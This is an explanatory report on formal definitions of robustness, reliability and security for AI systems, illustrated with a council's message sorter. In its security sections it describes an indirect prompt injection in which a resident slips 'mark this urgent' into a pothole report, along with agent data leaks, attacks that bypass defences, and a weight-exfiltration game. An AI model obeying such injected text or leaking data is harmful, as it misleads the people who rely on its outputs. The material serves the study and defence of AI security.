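The adversarial formula compares the label of the altered message with y, the correct label of the original. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found two other comparisons in the literature. Let f(x) be the label that the system gives and c(x) the label that is actually right. An altered input x′ counts as an error under each definition as follows:

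- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The system has changed its label.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The new label differs from the original truth.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The new label differs from the new truth.

In each case, the adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn input has at least one such x′ within distance r.

Suppose a resident writes about a noisy boiler and adds, "there is no smell of gas". The message is routine, but deleting the word "no" makes it urgent, and a system that still labels it "routine" misses a report of gas. The table compares how the definitions treat this deletion and a typo in a message that really does report gas.

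| Change | Right label | System's label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" deleted | Routine, then urgent | Routine, then urgent | Error | Error | No error |
| "No" deleted | Routine, then urgent | Routine both times | No error | No error | Error |
| Typo | Urgent both times | Routine both times | No error | Error | Error |
| Typo | Urgent both times | Routine, then urgent | Error | No error | No error |

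When "no" is deleted, only the error-region definition gives a sensible result. Under the other two, the system that recognises the gas leak counts as not robust and the one that ignores it counts as robust. The prediction-change definition also counts a system as robust if it is wrong both before and after the change, as the typo rows show.

The three definitions agree when two conditions hold. If the system classified the original input correctly, so that f(x) = c(x), the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions are equivalent. If the change is too small to alter the correct label, so that c(x′) = c(x), the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent. Both conditions hold when the system correctly classifies a photograph and the change to it is invisible to people, so the choice of definition hardly matters in that case.

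Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. Under this definition, a system that is always right has zero adversarial risk, as one would expect, whereas the other definitions can assign it a high risk. The drawback is that somebody has to work out the right label for every altered message, while a test for prediction change needs no labels. Diochnos and colleagues accept tests based on the other definitions as approximations when the right labels for altered messages are unavailable, but they want to keep the definition of adversarial risk separate from the method of estimating it.

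The definitions can give very different results for the same system. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" only if every feature on a list is present, and applied them to random strings of present and absent features. Suppose a system has learned a list of 20 features when the true list has only two, both of which are among the 20. By their formulas, an attacker has to change about ten features on average to alter the system's answer. Reaching an input that the system gets wrong takes at most three changes. This is because the system answers "no" to almost every input, so getting a "yes" usually takes many changes, while a few are enough to produce an input for which "no" is wrong.

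They also proved a limit on the robustness of every imperfect system in this setting. If a system errs on 1% of random strings of 10,000 features, an attacker who may change about 117 features in each string can raise the error rate to 50%, and one who may change about 234 can raise it to 99%. The definitions depend only on whether a harmful change exists, so the attacker in the proof has unlimited computing power. The proof also assumes uniformly random strings, which are very different from photographs and letters.

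### Certified radius

A search for the worst x′ can miss it if the tester does not search well enough. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). A certificate replaces the search with a proof that no change smaller than some radius R can alter the label.

Their method builds a new classifier out of an existing one. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each copy, asks the existing classifier to label them all, and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The label then stays the same for every change with an ℓ₂ size below

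R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The formula works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies. The old and new distributions overlap so much that the share of copies with the winning label can't fall far.

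Nobody knows p₁ exactly, so the assessor estimates a lower bound for it from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the assessor can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.993. When σ is 0.5, this bound gives a radius of about 1.23, though the true radius may be much larger.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At a radius of 0.5, their classifier gave correct and certified labels for 49% of test images, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. Certifying a radius of 3.0 required more noise, and the figures fell to 12% and 44%. These results are from 2019, but they give a sense of how much accuracy can be lost in exchange for a guarantee. The radii are also small. A change of size 1.0 can turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on a scale of 255.

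A certified radius is a lower bound on the true radius, which can be hard to compute, as *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (2021) notes. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If the certificate covers changes up to 0.64 and an attack succeeds at 0.9, the true radius is between 0.64 and 0.9. The certificate applies to the new classifier, not the one it was built from. It guarantees only that the label stays constant (it rules out "prediction change", in the terms used by Diochnos and colleagues), so a wrong label can also have a large certified radius.

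### Drops and ratios

An evaluator who has tested a system in two conditions has to turn the two scores into a statement about robustness. Suppose the council tests three suppliers' systems on equal numbers of urgent and routine messages, first in tidy English and then with added typos.

| | Accuracy, tidy | Accuracy, typos | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 1.00 |
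| System B | 82% | 80% | 2 points | 0.98 |
| System C | 97% | 84% | 13 points | 0.87 |

Robustness can be measured as the ratio of accuracy under a perturbation to accuracy in ordinary conditions. Lassiter and Bent list this measure for agents, with separate ratios for tool failures, changes to the environment and rephrased instructions. They cap it at 1, so a system that improves under a perturbation gets no extra credit.

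System C is less robust than system B by both ratio and drop, but it gives more correct answers in both conditions and therefore in any mixture of them. System A has a perfect ratio because it labels everything routine. Freiesleben and Grote accept that robustness is relative to a starting point, and consider the analysis meaningful only for a model that already does well under ordinary conditions. This requirement excludes system A but does not change the comparison between B and C.

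The council should buy system C if typos like those in the test are the worst it expects. The ratio is still a useful warning. System C's errors rise more than fivefold, from 3 in 100 to 16 in 100, so heavier typos might well push it below system B. Publishing both scores or setting a minimum standard avoids the problem. If the council requires 80% accuracy with typos, system B only just passes and system C passes more comfortably.

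*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* makes the more basic objection that measuring robustness with accuracy and similar scores lacks a theoretical justification, and it derives another measure from a theory of model validation. The objection has some force, since accuracy under a shift depends on both how good a system is and how much the shift affects it. But a buyer needs to know both, and can work them out from the system's accuracy with and without the shift.

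When each task has several perturbed versions, average success also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated on a few tasks or spread across many. Lassiter and Bent give one formula for average success over all perturbed versions of all tasks, and another that counts a task as a success only if the agent succeeds on every version. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, each in five phrasings, and succeeds in 90% of the 500 attempts. The stricter score is also 90% if the 50 failures all fall on the same ten tasks, but only 50% if they fall on 50 different tasks.

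### Language and agents

Small distances work for images because a slight change to every pixel is usually invisible and doesn't affect the correct label, but they are an imperfect guide even there. In an example from Wang and colleagues' survey of image recognition, a photograph of a car should keep its label when rotated by up to five degrees. Such a rotation can change a large share of the pixels, so the rotated photograph may be far outside a small ℓ₂ distance from the original, even though any person would call the two pictures the same.

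In language, distance is a much worse guide to meaning. Deleting "no" from the boiler message removes two letters and reverses the correct label. But Lassiter and Bent expect an agent to give the same response to "What's on my calendar tomorrow?" and "pls lmk what i have planned for the next day", which share almost no words. A limit on the number of edits would therefore exclude this harmless paraphrase but allow the deletion that changes the meaning.

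Agents also face changes that have no obvious size. In another example from Lassiter and Bent, an agent reads out graduates' names from a table with first names in one column and surnames in the next, then somebody swaps the columns. Every entry has moved, but the task is the same, and a robust agent still reads the first name first. Similarly, there is no particular distance between a working tool and one that stops responding.

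Recent work replaces distance between inputs with named types of change. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, suggests that two inputs to a language model could count as similar if they are synonymous. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots, uses changes such as moving an object, placing an obstacle in the robot's path and altering the camera's calibration. A robot model trained on ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks averaged a robustness score of 70.1% on tasks it was not trained on, while existing models scored between 28.0% and 47.9%.

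The average of 70.1% covers a wide range of scores. With obstacles in the path, the newly trained model scored 96.3%, while every existing model scored below 20%. With a changed camera calibration, the same model scored only 20.8%, and a buyer who saw only the average would have no reason to expect trouble from a knocked camera. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* suggests that robustness carries over to new tasks more easily when a change leaves the task's constraints intact than when the robot has to readjust the link between what it sees and how it moves.

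When robustness is defined over a named family of changes, somebody has to judge whether each change preserved the meaning. "I can't smell gas" and "I'm not sure I can smell gas" look like paraphrases, but a cautious duty officer would treat them differently. If the tester treats them as equivalent, a system that correctly labels them differently is penalised. Diochnos and colleagues found the same fault in definitions that ignore the correct label for the changed input. A tester also can't be sure of having sampled the worst paraphrase, so a claim about a family of rewordings normally rests on examples rather than proof.

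### One definition or many

Freiesleben and Grote believe that a single general definition of robustness is possible. They reject the view that "robustness" is an umbrella term for unrelated things, and show that the four parts of their definition fit cases as different as attacks on images and unstable explanations. Tamponi and colleagues build on this account but doubt that anyone can test a general definition. For example, a model could be called robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output, but which changes and outputs matter, and how small the changes must be, depend on the particular use.

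They support this by comparing two medical studies. In both, a neural network classified images to detect disease, and researchers checked how well its scores separated sick patients from healthy ones before and after a change. In the kidney cancer study, researchers deliberately altered tissue images using six attack methods at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, they switched from chest X-rays taken at a hospital in Shenzhen to X-rays taken in the United States. These changes are so different that passing one test is no evidence of passing the other.

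The two positions are compatible. Freiesleben and Grote's definition leaves four things to be specified, and Tamponi and colleagues show that nobody can specify them without knowing what the system is for. A general definition like this helps readers see what a robustness claim leaves out. It doesn't provide a common scale, so there is no answer to whether the cancer model is more robust than the tuberculosis model.

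Hornischer raises a problem that remains even when a definition of robustness is fully specified. Suppose the council requires that adding, deleting or replacing one letter never change the sorter's label for any message. A series of these changes can turn any message into any other, so every message must get the same label. The council could limit the requirement to messages people would send, since most strings along the way are gibberish, but the same problem can still arise. Hornischer's proof for images assumes only that small steps can lead from any realistic image to any other through realistic images.

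His main result doesn't depend on distance at all. It starts from four principles that seem hard to deny:

- If a system shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a trustworthy behaviour is absent for some input, there is an input for which it is robustly absent.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the claim that nobody can easily trick the system into it when it is absent.

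Together these imply that a trustworthy behaviour has no borderline cases. Real tasks nearly always have some, such as the broken lift that two duty officers would label differently, so at least one principle must be dropped or the notion of robustness weakened.

Hornischer considers two weaker notions of robustness. The first lets the safe distance shrink to almost nothing for inputs near a boundary between labels. This is too lenient because a typical neural network's output changes continuously, so nearly any classifier would count as robust, however badly trained. The second requires only that most nearby inputs, weighted by closeness, get the same label. He finds this probabilistic version promising but unsettled. It resembles Cohen and colleagues' use of noisy copies, and it extends to systems that answer partly at random. A behaviour of such a system could count as robust if its probability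 exceeds a chosen threshold, which is close to consistency.

Another option is to let the system decline to answer. Wang and colleagues' survey describes a proposal by Leino and colleagues to add an output that means "no prediction". The system places a buffer between any two labels, wide enough that no input labelled urgent lies within the chosen distance of one labelled routine. For the council, messages in the buffer would go to a member of staff. A wider buffer protects against larger changes but sends more messages to staff, so the council would have to decide how much extra reading it is willing to do for that protection.

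## Formal definitions of security

A robustness claim covers a stated set of changes, whatever causes them. Security involves an attacker who chooses the changes, watches the results and tries again. Defining security for a particular system first requires specifying the assets (what needs protecting), the policy (who may do what with them) and the threat model.

Without a policy, nobody can tell an attack from ordinary use. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a file. The same instruction may be part of a clean-up that an authorised user requested or an attempt to destroy data. Likewise, "mark this urgent" is legitimate when it comes from the council's duty officer, but it is an attack when the man reporting the pothole slips it into his message.

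Siu and colleagues write the policy as a graph. Its nodes are users, tools, files and web pages, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may access or influence the second. The council's graph would have an arrow from each tenant to their own repair record but none to a neighbour's. An action is secure only if it has four properties at the moment the agent takes it:

- Task alignment: the agent is pursuing an objective that its user authorised.
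- Action alignment: the action serves that objective.
- Source authorisation: the instruction came from an authenticated source.
- Data isolation: information moves only where the graph permits.

The pothole line violates source authorisation, because residents have no authority to instruct the model. It also violates action alignment, because a false "urgent" label doesn't help the council sort its messages. Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a violation of both.

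To check source authorisation, an assessor has to know which part of the input caused the action, but neural networks don't provide that information. Siu and colleagues therefore assume idealised functions that supply it, and accept that perfect versions may not exist in practice. This means a tester can only approximate their precise definition.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Most lists of what to protect start with confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that Avižienis and colleagues combined under security. The international standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security by these three properties, as Zhao (2026) points out in *此安全非彼安全*, an article on translating "safety" and "security" into Chinese. Under the standard, information security may also involve other properties, including reliability.

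The table shows how the three properties apply to the council's system, assuming the council later lets it book repairs. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training.

| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A resident obtains a neighbour's medical details | Somebody adds false examples to the training set | Somebody deletes the message archive |
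| Model weights | A contractor copies them | A contractor alters them so that one street's messages are never urgent | Ransomware locks the file |
| Outputs | An outsider reads the labels | A pothole gets the label "urgent" | Thousands of junk messages delay every label |
| Tool permissions | An outsider learns which tools the agent may use | Injected text makes the agent book a repair | Injected bookings use up the day's limit |

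Attacks on permissions are less familiar than other kinds of attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent whose user has secretly allowed or forbidden an internal tool. An attacker who gets the agent to try the tool, and can see whether the attempt is refused, learns which the user chose. In another example, an agent may send only one message per run, so if an injection makes it send a message first, it can't send the real reply.

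Formal work does not cover confidentiality, integrity and availability equally. Siu and colleagues consider attackers who want to violate confidentiality or integrity, and Dongol's proofs cover only information leaks. A system could meet either definition and still stop working under a flood of junk messages. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) includes availability by requiring every result to pass a single yes-or-no test, which can combine as many conditions as the designer wants.

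Villa and colleagues also distinguish security from completeness, which means behaving as expected when nobody is attacking. They show that existing approaches to keeping training data confidential conflict with completeness. A model's answers are useful because they draw on what it learned in training, so they inevitably reveal some of it to users. They recommend leaving private data out of the training set, or training a separate model on that data and letting only authorised people see its outputs.

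### Classes of attack

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that classify or predict, the main classes are:

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input to a finished model to get a wrong output.
- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before it goes into use.
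- Privacy attacks: the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model, sometimes enough to copy the model.

For generative systems, NIST's classes include attacks on the supply chain of data and models, direct attacks by the person writing the prompt, and indirect prompt injection through material the model reads. NIST also recognises misuse, in which somebody gets a system to help with something harmful that its developers tried to prevent.

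The pothole attack is indirect because the council is the user and the resident's message is material for the model to read. If the council replaced the sorter with a chatbot for residents, the resident would be the user, and the same message would be a direct attack.

Villa and colleagues formalize a similar scheme as settings in a mathematical model. The settings specify whether the attacker can tamper with training, supply text to the finished system, or inspect the AI model's internals. The resident can only supply text, so a proof of security against a contractor who can do all three also applies to the resident.

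### Security as a game

Cryptographers define security through a game between an attacker and a challenger. In a common version, the challenger creates a secret key, encrypts one of two messages chosen by a coin toss, and asks the attacker which one it was. The rules specify what help the attacker gets. According to *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can break ciphers, one standard game lets the attacker ask for the decryption of any encrypted text except the one it has to identify.

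Guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance from one half:

advantage = |P(correct answer) − 1/2|

A system is secure if no attacker in a stated class has an advantage greater than a stated bound. *CryptanalysisBench* distinguishes skill from luck by running 20 separate games and counting a cipher as broken only if the agent wins at least 17. An agent guessing at random would win that many about once in 800 attempts.

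Formal definitions of security usually cover every efficient attacker, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter λ, such as the length of the key. They usually require the attacker's advantage to be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as λ grows. An advantage of 2^(−λ) is negligible, and at λ = 128 it is about 3 in 10³⁹. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) applies these definitions to watermarks, which are hidden signals in generated text.

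Other researchers have designed games for language models:

- In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), the attacker sends a fixed number of prompts to a model that holds secret context, and tries to infer a yes-or-no fact about it from harmless-looking answers. The attacker can first practise on a public copy of the model, where the owner of the secret won't notice.
- In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the attacker tries to smuggle out model weights. The game replaces the weights with a random string of bits, and the attacker wins if the string can be rebuilt from a message of limited length and anything prepared beforehand.

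A cryptographer can make an attack harder by choosing a longer key, but there is no comparable setting for how well a language model ignores injected text. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, therefore use a fixed bound ε. They require that for every efficient attacker,

|P(Bad | O) − P(Bad | O₀)| ≤ ε whenever L(O) = L(O₀)

O is the untrusted text the attacker supplies, and O₀ is a harmless text used for comparison. L picks out the content that the policy allows the agent to use, which must be the same in O and O₀. Bad is a stated violation, such as labelling a pothole urgent. Suppose the sorter labels the plain pothole report urgent 2% of the time, and 30% of the time when the resident adds his line. The attacker's advantage is then 28 percentage points, so the system fails for any ε below 0.28.

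Alpay and Alpay apply this definition to three games, in which an attacker tries to override an instruction, obtain another customer's secret, or trigger a forbidden action. They test for violations by planting unique markers and searching the output for them. A marker in the output proves a violation, but the model could also reveal a secret in other words, so finding no marker doesn't prove security. A test also covers only the attacks that somebody tried, whereas the definition covers every efficient attacker.

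They distinguish defences that label untrusted text from defences that remove it or block the resulting action. A warning in the prompt may make the model less likely to obey, but the injected text still reaches it. Where the council uses both a filter and a final check, the probability that a forbidden action goes ahead is at most

r × (q × p + (1 − q) × δ)

Here q is the probability that the filter lets the injected text through, p is the probability that the model then obeys it, δ is the probability that the model proposes the forbidden action without seeing the text, and r is the probability that the final check misses it. If q is 10%, p is 20%, δ is 0.1% and r is 5%, the result is about 1 in 1,000.

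### Why a low failure rate is not enough

An attack that succeeds once in 1,000 tries is a serious threat if the attacker can keep trying. If the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% at 693 tries and 95% at 2,995. The council normally receives 1,000 messages in two and a half days, but a simple program could send that many much faster.

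To keep the attacker's chance of success below 1% over 1,000 tries, the council would need to keep the chance per try to no more than about 1 in 100,000. Limiting the attacker to ten tries would have the same effect without any change to the model. The limit only works if the attacker can't get more tries by opening new accounts, so the threat model has to include the number of tries.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a particular sentence always fails, sending it again is useless, but an attacker can learn from each failure and change the wording. An average success rate of 1 in 1,000 might come from one sentence that always works and 999 that never do, and an attacker who finds that sentence can succeed every time. Dongol cites research in which attacks tailored to each defence got past twelve recent defences, though the reported attack success rates for most of them had been near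 zero.

The average is the right quantity for a reliability claim because ordinary residents don't search for messages that the sorter gets wrong. Attackers do, so the average is useful for a security claim only with a limit on how often, and how cleverly, they can try.

### Security as information flow

Other definitions limit where information can travel inside a system. The classic one is noninterference, which requires that two runs differing only in their secrets look identical to an attacker. Its counterpart for integrity requires that two runs differing only in untrusted input take the same privileged actions.

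The second requirement would rule out the council's sorter, because residents' messages are untrusted and are supposed to determine which cases go to the duty officer. A workable definition has to allow the model to use a message as evidence but not to follow instructions in it. Alpay and Alpay do this with L, which keeps the permitted content the same in both texts, so that only the added instruction can explain a difference in the label.

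Confidentiality raises the same problem. Dongol describes an assistant whose user has authorised it to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. This assistant violates noninterference because its replies depend on private data. The usual remedy is to write a policy for each task stating what the assistant may release. Dongol instead compares the assistant with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text.

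An agent has relative security if, whenever an attacker can tell two possible values of the private data apart by observing the agent, the attacker could also do so by observing the reference agent on some input. If an email tricks the assistant into sending the calendar, this isn't a leak by Dongol's definition, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar from the reference agent by asking for a meeting. If the email also tricks the assistant into sending a password reset code, that is a leak, because the reference agent never sends the code.

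Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that a simple defence is enough for a large class of agents. As soon as an agent first reads untrusted content, the defence permanently withdraws every tool that injected text could make it call. Suppose an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and writes her a summary. If it can still open web pages after reading the email, an injected instruction could make it send the number out in a web request. Withdrawing that tool when the agent opens the email blocks the request, but a control that takes effect even slightly later could let the request through.

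The proof covers any plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted content. In the proof, the attacker decides which texts the model obeys and when, on a schedule fixed in advance, but each injection can trigger only one tool call. The proof does not cover agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. The definition also excludes attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, such as the pothole attack.

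Relative security depends on what the attacker can see. Dongol writes, "A defence is secure only for a stated attacker model." Suppose Alice approves the exact wording of each reply, and an injected instruction tells the agent to send a private value. The monitor allows the agent to send the value only if it matches the approved reply. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing, but one who also times them can find out whether the value matches the reply.

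The same method exposes a weakness in tagging private data. CaMeL is a defence that tags private values and checks them before every tool call. In a design modelled on CaMeL, the monitor stops the agent from sending a tagged value. But the agent can still send an untagged 1 or 0 depending on private notes, which reveals something about the notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, but Dongol did not model it.

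The basic definition of relative security can be too weak. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether a guess at a four-digit code is right, and an injection makes the real agent send the whole code. A wrong guess rules out only one of 10,000 possibilities, while the injection reveals the answer. The real agent still meets the definition, because for any two codes there is a guess that would distinguish them in the reference agent. Dongol gives a stricter version in which the inputs used for comparison can't depend on the secret.

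Making an agent useless is also an easy way to make it secure. A monitor that refuses every tool call satisfies Dongol's definition, and removing the email tool prevents legitimate replies as well as injected ones. The council would have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

### Security and robustness

If a contractor copies the sorter's weights, the council loses an asset, but the sorter still finds 19 of 20 urgent messages. No robustness test would detect the theft, because the system's behaviour hasn't changed.

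Robustness and security overlap in evasion attacks, where an attacker searches for the version of an input that the model handles worst. A robustness guarantee helps only against changes within its stated limits. For example, a certificate that covers up to three swapped letters would not cover the resident's extra sentence.

### Security and safety

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that the system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. If the sorter overlooks a gas leak by mistake and endangers the tenant, that is a safety problem. It is a security problem if an outsider corrupts the training data.

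The test is less clear when an attack causes an accident. Zhao gives the example of a cyberattack that makes a train's brakes fail, where harm passes from the environment to the system and back. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) treats the attacker's success as a failure of security and the later injury as a matter of safety. This division works for the train, and also if so many people use the pothole trick that a real gas leak has to wait behind dozens of false alarms.

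Other cases are harder to fit. A burst pipe that destroys the council's server is harm from the environment to the system, but few people would call it a security failure, because there was no attacker. A contractor who steals the weights is an attacker, but Bloomfield and Rushby count people as part of the wider system, so it is unclear whether the harm came from outside. A fraudster who uses a working chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners does not harm the system itself.

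Villa and colleagues define safety as preventing unintentional harm and security as stopping people who intend harm. Distinguishing the two by intent handles the burst pipe, the contractor and the fraudster better than the direction test does. But it classifies the cause rather than the injury, so the train passengers would still need protection under both headings. The direction test is still a useful first question, provided that somebody also asks whether there is an adversary and who gets hurt.

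Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that attacks can harm the environment too and mention a slogan used in British guidance, "if it's not secure it's not safe". Zhao takes the slogan to mean that a security problem can defeat a safety argument, not that the two words mean the same thing. In his example, the developers of a self-driving car claim to have dealt with every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car detects objects. A reviewer who looks only for missing hazards might never ask how the developers protect the updates.

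## What standards and laws say, and where they disagree

A researcher can choose a definition to suit one experiment. A standards committee has to write one for thousands of different systems, and a legislature has to write one that a court can apply. Most official definitions of reliability and robustness for AI come from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish standards together. Five of their documents matter most here:

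- ISO/IEC 22989 is a general vocabulary of AI.
- ISO/IEC TS 5723 is a vocabulary of trustworthiness.
- ISO/IEC TR 24028 is an overview of trustworthiness in AI.
- ISO/IEC 25059 is a model of quality for AI systems, broken down into characteristics.
- ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 is an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks.

"TR" stands for technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. "TS" stands for technical specification, which a committee can publish when a subject isn't ready for a full standard.

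NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), from the European Defence Agency's TAID Working Group, covers military systems and defines dozens of properties in an annex. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only legally binding text in the table below.

| Text | Reliability | Robustness | Security or resilience |
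|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | "Consistent intended behaviour and results" | Keeping the level of performance "under any circumstances" | Resilience is quick recovery after an incident |
| TS 5723 (2022) | Performing "as required, without failure, for a given time interval" | Keeping the level of performance "under a variety of circumstances" | Resilience is keeping functions going through change, and degrading gracefully |
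| TR 24028 (2020) | A part of robustness | Keeping the level of performance "under any circumstances" | Both are characteristics of trustworthiness |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | Performing specified functions under specified conditions for a specified time | Keeping the "level of functional correctness under any circumstances" | Security is a characteristic separate from reliability |
| TR 24029-1 (2021) | Not its subject | Same as ISO/IEC 22989, but mainly about changes in input data | Not its subject |
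| NIST framework (2023) | Same as TS 5723 | Same as TS 5723 | Secure systems maintain "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" |
| TAID Working Group (2025) | Same as ISO/IEC 22989, plus consistently correct output | Keeping performance "as intended by their developers, under any circumstances" | Separate entries for confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | No definition, but systems must "perform consistently" | Being "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Being resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" |

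The TS 5723 definition of reliability is close to the classical one, so the council can express it as a number, such as the 72% chance of a full week without a hang. The ISO/IEC 22989 definition includes neither a period nor conditions, so a supplier could call a system reliable after it had worked well for a single afternoon.

"Resilience" has different meanings in different rows of the table. Suppose the council's sorter crashes whenever a message contains an emoji and restarts within five seconds. Because it recovers quickly, it is resilient under ISO/IEC 22989 and would do well on the TAID Working Group's measure, mean time to recovery. Under Article 15, resilience means withstanding errors and faults, so the crashes count against the sorter.

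### Which property contains the other

In ISO/IEC 25059, robustness is one of five parts of reliability. The other four (maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability) come from an older model of software quality. In ISO/IEC 22989 and TR 24028, reliability is instead part of robustness, along with resilience. Wang and colleagues pointed out this conflict after comparing the standards, some of them in draft.

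Suppose one version of the sorter copes well with typos and translations but hangs overnight every few weeks, whatever messages it receives. Under ISO/IEC 25059, it is strong on robustness but weak on reliability overall. Under ISO/IEC 22989, it can't be fully robust, because robustness includes reliability. A second version never hangs and does well on tidy English, but it misses a third of the urgent messages that contain typos. The council can call this version reliable but not robust under ISO/IEC 22989, while under ISO/IEC 25059 its trouble with typos is a weakness in reliability.

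If the council's contract requires only "a reliable system", whether the system must give good results on messages with typos depends on which of the two standards' definitions applies.

Wang and colleagues find it reasonable that ISO/IEC 25059 puts robustness inside reliability. Nobody can fully specify what an AI system should do, they argue, so robustness is a natural part of assuring its reliability. Meyer's textbook had also put robustness inside reliability. But it also makes sense to put reliability inside robustness, because a system that performs well in all circumstances must perform well in ordinary ones.

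Other bodies combine the two schemes. The TAID Working Group cites ISO/IEC 22989 for both reliability and robustness, but then lists robustness to adversarially altered inputs as a measure of reliability, which is closer to ISO/IEC 25059. Its other measures include accuracy on familiar data, the ability to recognise unfamiliar data, and well-judged confidence. The annex credits the list to "Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability", an article from an American research centre. NIST's framework discusses robustness under the heading "Valid and Reliable".

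No experiment could show which order is right, because the committees are only grouping the same tests under different headings. A buyer can avoid the problem by listing the tests (hangs per month, recall on inputs with typos) and leaving the headings to the supplier. The conflict may also change, since a new edition of ISO/IEC 25059 was under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059 rev* records that in August 2024 the European committee approved a project to adopt the revision.

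### What "performance" means

A 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059 defined robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its level of performance. In the published text, the committee replaced "performance" with "functional correctness", which means giving correct results to the precision needed. According to a note reproduced by arc42, a resource for software architects, the committee made the change because software engineers typically use "performance" to mean speed and efficiency, while people in AI use it to mean how well a system does its intended tasks. The standard belongs to a family of software-quality standards that already had a characteristic called "performance efficiency", so the committee had to distinguish the two meanings.

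Suppose that in a flood week the sorter takes four seconds to label a message instead of one, but still finds 19 out of 20 urgent messages. A software engineer might report that its performance has fallen by three quarters, while a machine-learning engineer would report no change. The sorter is robust by the published definition. It would also be robust if it labelled each message correctly but took two hours to do so, even though the tenant with the gas leak should have had an answer within an hour. The council therefore needs a separate requirement for speed.

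The AI Act adds a third meaning of performance, the "ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose" (quoted in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging). The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, sets that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Performance therefore includes speed as well as correct labels if the purpose is "helping staff find emergencies quickly", but might not include speed if the purpose is "assigning one of two labels". The draft standard lists changes in performance, in resource use and in the accuracy of predictions as separate things a system may need to record, so it evidently doesn't treat performance as accuracy alone.

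### Why nobody can test "any circumstances"

Most of the ISO/IEC definitions include the phrase "under any circumstances". Taken literally, the phrase sets a requirement that no system can meet, since it covers even a power cut in the server room. Even if a system did meet it, no finite series of tests could prove that.

ISO/IEC 25059 defines robustness as a "degree" but doesn't say how to combine results from different circumstances. Suppose the sorter finds 95% of urgent messages in tidy English, 65% in messages with typos and none during a power cut. If an assessor uses the worst case, this system and every other will score zero. An average depends on how often each circumstance occurs, and the definition gives no frequencies. It also doesn't set a tolerance, so it is unclear whether a fall from 95% to 94% counts as maintaining the level.

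The committees knew that systems have limits. According to Tamponi and colleagues, TR 24029-1 says that a model can work well across different data within one field and fail completely on data from an unrelated one. A draft of its second part, on formal methods, defines a "domain" as the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment, and says that a neural network can achieve its goals only on appropriate inputs. TR 24028 describes a robust classifier as one that consistently handles known inputs and others that are not very different from them. An assessor could test this once someone has decided how much an input must differ to count as "very different".

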